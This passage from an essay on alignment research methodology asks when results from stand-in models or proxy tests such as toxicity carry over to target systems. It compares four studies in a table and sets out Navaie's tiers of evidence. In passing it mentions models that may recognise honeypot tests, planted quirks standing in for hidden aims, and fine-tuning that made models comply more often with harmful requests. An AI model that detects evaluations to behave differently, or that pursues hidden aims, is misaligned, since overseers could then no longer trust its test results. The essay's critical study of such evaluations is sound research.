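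Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average rank correlation of only 0.107. Noisy scores may explain part of this, but the evaluations were probably much less alike than ten toxicity tests would be. Such a low correlation is evidence against using one narrow score as an indicator of alignment. It also means that a single trick is less likely to explain an improvement on many evaluations at once.

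Researchers should estimate which way each known difference between the stand-in and the target biases the result. If every known difference makes the stand-in easier, the method will probably do worse on the target. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) compared six tasks and found that misalignment spread further between subjects when the model had learned the task well. If good behavior follows the same pattern, civility may spread further than a trait that is harder to learn.

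Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways unrelated to the chosen trait, which Hunter and colleagues call drift. In their experiments, fine-tuning moved a Qwen assistant back toward its base model. To allow for drift, *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) counts a failure as a result of the training data only if it increases by more than it would after harmless fine-tuning.

Finally, researchers should check past predictions from the stand-in. The percentages in the invented example could come from counting how many of the methods that turned out not to improve values had succeeded on toxicity. Without that count, the likelihood ratio is a guess, and guesses about how training generalizes are not yet very good. Hunter and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to predict the side effects of fine-tuning without seeing the results. Its best forecasts correlated at about 0.35 with the actual effects, half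 the correlation from running the same training on other models. Some effects were the opposite of what human psychology would suggest. For example, training models to be more cooperative made them care less about users and comply more often with harmful requests.

### Four cases

The table applies these conditions to the DPO experiment on GPT-2 medium, Liu and colleagues' study of how training on one value affects others, Anthropic's training on advice about ethical dilemmas, and tests of interpretability tools on planted quirks.

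| | DPO and toxic language | Similarity between values | Advice about dilemmas | Planted quirks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad conclusion | DPO would also leave a model able to lie | Similar activations predict which values change together | Training on advice improves behavior in general | Tools that find planted quirks will find natural ones |
| States systems and phenomena | Partly: toxicity was a case study for DPO | Yes: 66 values, in models of up to 32 billion parameters | Partly: clear for agents, vague for values | Partly: harmless quirks represent many possible aims |
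| Compares stages | Only by conjecture for honesty | Partly: compares activations, not how a model chooses | No: the evidence is behavioral | Partly: identifies traces of narrow training |
| Measures the behavior | Partly: Jigsaw's labels shaped training and scoring | Partly: a language model judges the choices | Partly: models may recognize honeypots | Yes: researchers know which quirk they planted |
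| Holds across unlike cases | Partly: several models, but other training methods differ | Partly: two training methods, but only two model families | Partly: models from two companies | No: results vary with quirk, recipe and base model |
| Tests far from training | No: the tests were toxicity prompts | Yes: tests values left out of training | Yes: advice in chat improved actions by agents | Partly: integrated training is closer to the real case |
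| Estimates direction of differences | Partly: honesty involves conflicts that toxicity lacks | No: the effect of larger models is unknown | Partly: selecting data by honeypot score inflates that score | No: traces help tools, and damage can hinder them |
| Checks past predictions | Partly: retained capabilities held up, the toxic neurons did not | Yes, within these models: a correlation of 0.45 | Once: similar training helped Gemini | No: this needs real models with known hidden aims |

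None of these cases meets every condition, but some conclusions don't require them all. To show that a failure is possible, researchers mainly need a clear claim and a valid measure. The results on planted quirks are good evidence that the way researchers plant a quirk can change a tool's score, but they don't tell us much about whether the tool will work on real models. The advice data comes closest to supporting a conclusion about values, mainly because the tests were so unlike the training. But the researchers did not trace how advice changed the models' actions, so it is hard to predict when the method would stop working.

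### Objections to the conditions

Researchers can meet several of these conditions with little or no knowledge of the target. They can state a claim, validate a measure, and repeat an experiment with other behaviors and training methods using only models they already have. This weakens the objection that the conditions bring back the extrapolator's circle by requiring researchers to understand the target first.

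Other conditions require partial knowledge, which may be easy to get. Hunter and colleagues found that instructing a model to show a trait predicted the side effects of fine-tuning it on that trait, with a correlation of 0.58. Researchers could therefore learn something about a target model before training it. Putting eight examples of the trait in the prompt instead predicted the side effects well in a Qwen base model (0.67) but poorly in the assistant made from it (0.16).

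A more serious objection is that future systems may differ in kind from today's, so no current stand-in represents them. Navaie (2026) accepts in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that no finite set of tests can fully assure the safety of a general-purpose system, because its possible inputs and outputs are effectively unlimited.

Even for a fixed system, passing many tests can't rule out rare failures. If a model passes *n* independent tests drawn from the situations it will face, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million at that confidence would take about 3 million such tests, and a new model would need new tests. The conditions can't remove this limit, but they do require researchers to say which systems a result covers, so that others know when to test again, such as after the change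 from chat assistants to agents.

Some researchers may also feel that their work is too urgent to wait for this much evidence. It doesn't have to wait, because the evidence they need depends on how people will use the result. Navaie proposes four tiers:

- For exploratory work, researchers label their conjectures, keep a record of uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest.
- For claims that guide research agendas, they also plan the analysis in advance, report negative results and provide what others need to replicate the work.
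- For claims that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures, they also need an independent replication or an organized attempt to break the result.
- For claims that justify deploying a model, they have to meet all of Navaie's requirements, except where publishing information would be dangerous.

In the invented example, a toxicity test is a reasonable way to decide which methods to study further. Suppose 10 of 100 methods would align a model's values. The test passes 9 of these and 63 of the other 90, so researchers can drop 28 methods while losing only one good one. But deploying a model on this evidence would be reckless, because 63 of the 72 methods that passed would not align its values.

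Navaie's pilot review of ten alignment papers suggests that the higher tiers are far from normal practice. None of the papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central result, though nine discussed their limitations substantively. Navaie assessed the papers alone, and with so small a sample, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. Nobody knows yet whether papers that follow the proposed standards are right more often. Navaie expects few companies to adopt the standards voluntarily, since they would pay for checks that their competitors skip. The review suggests that funders spend 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims.
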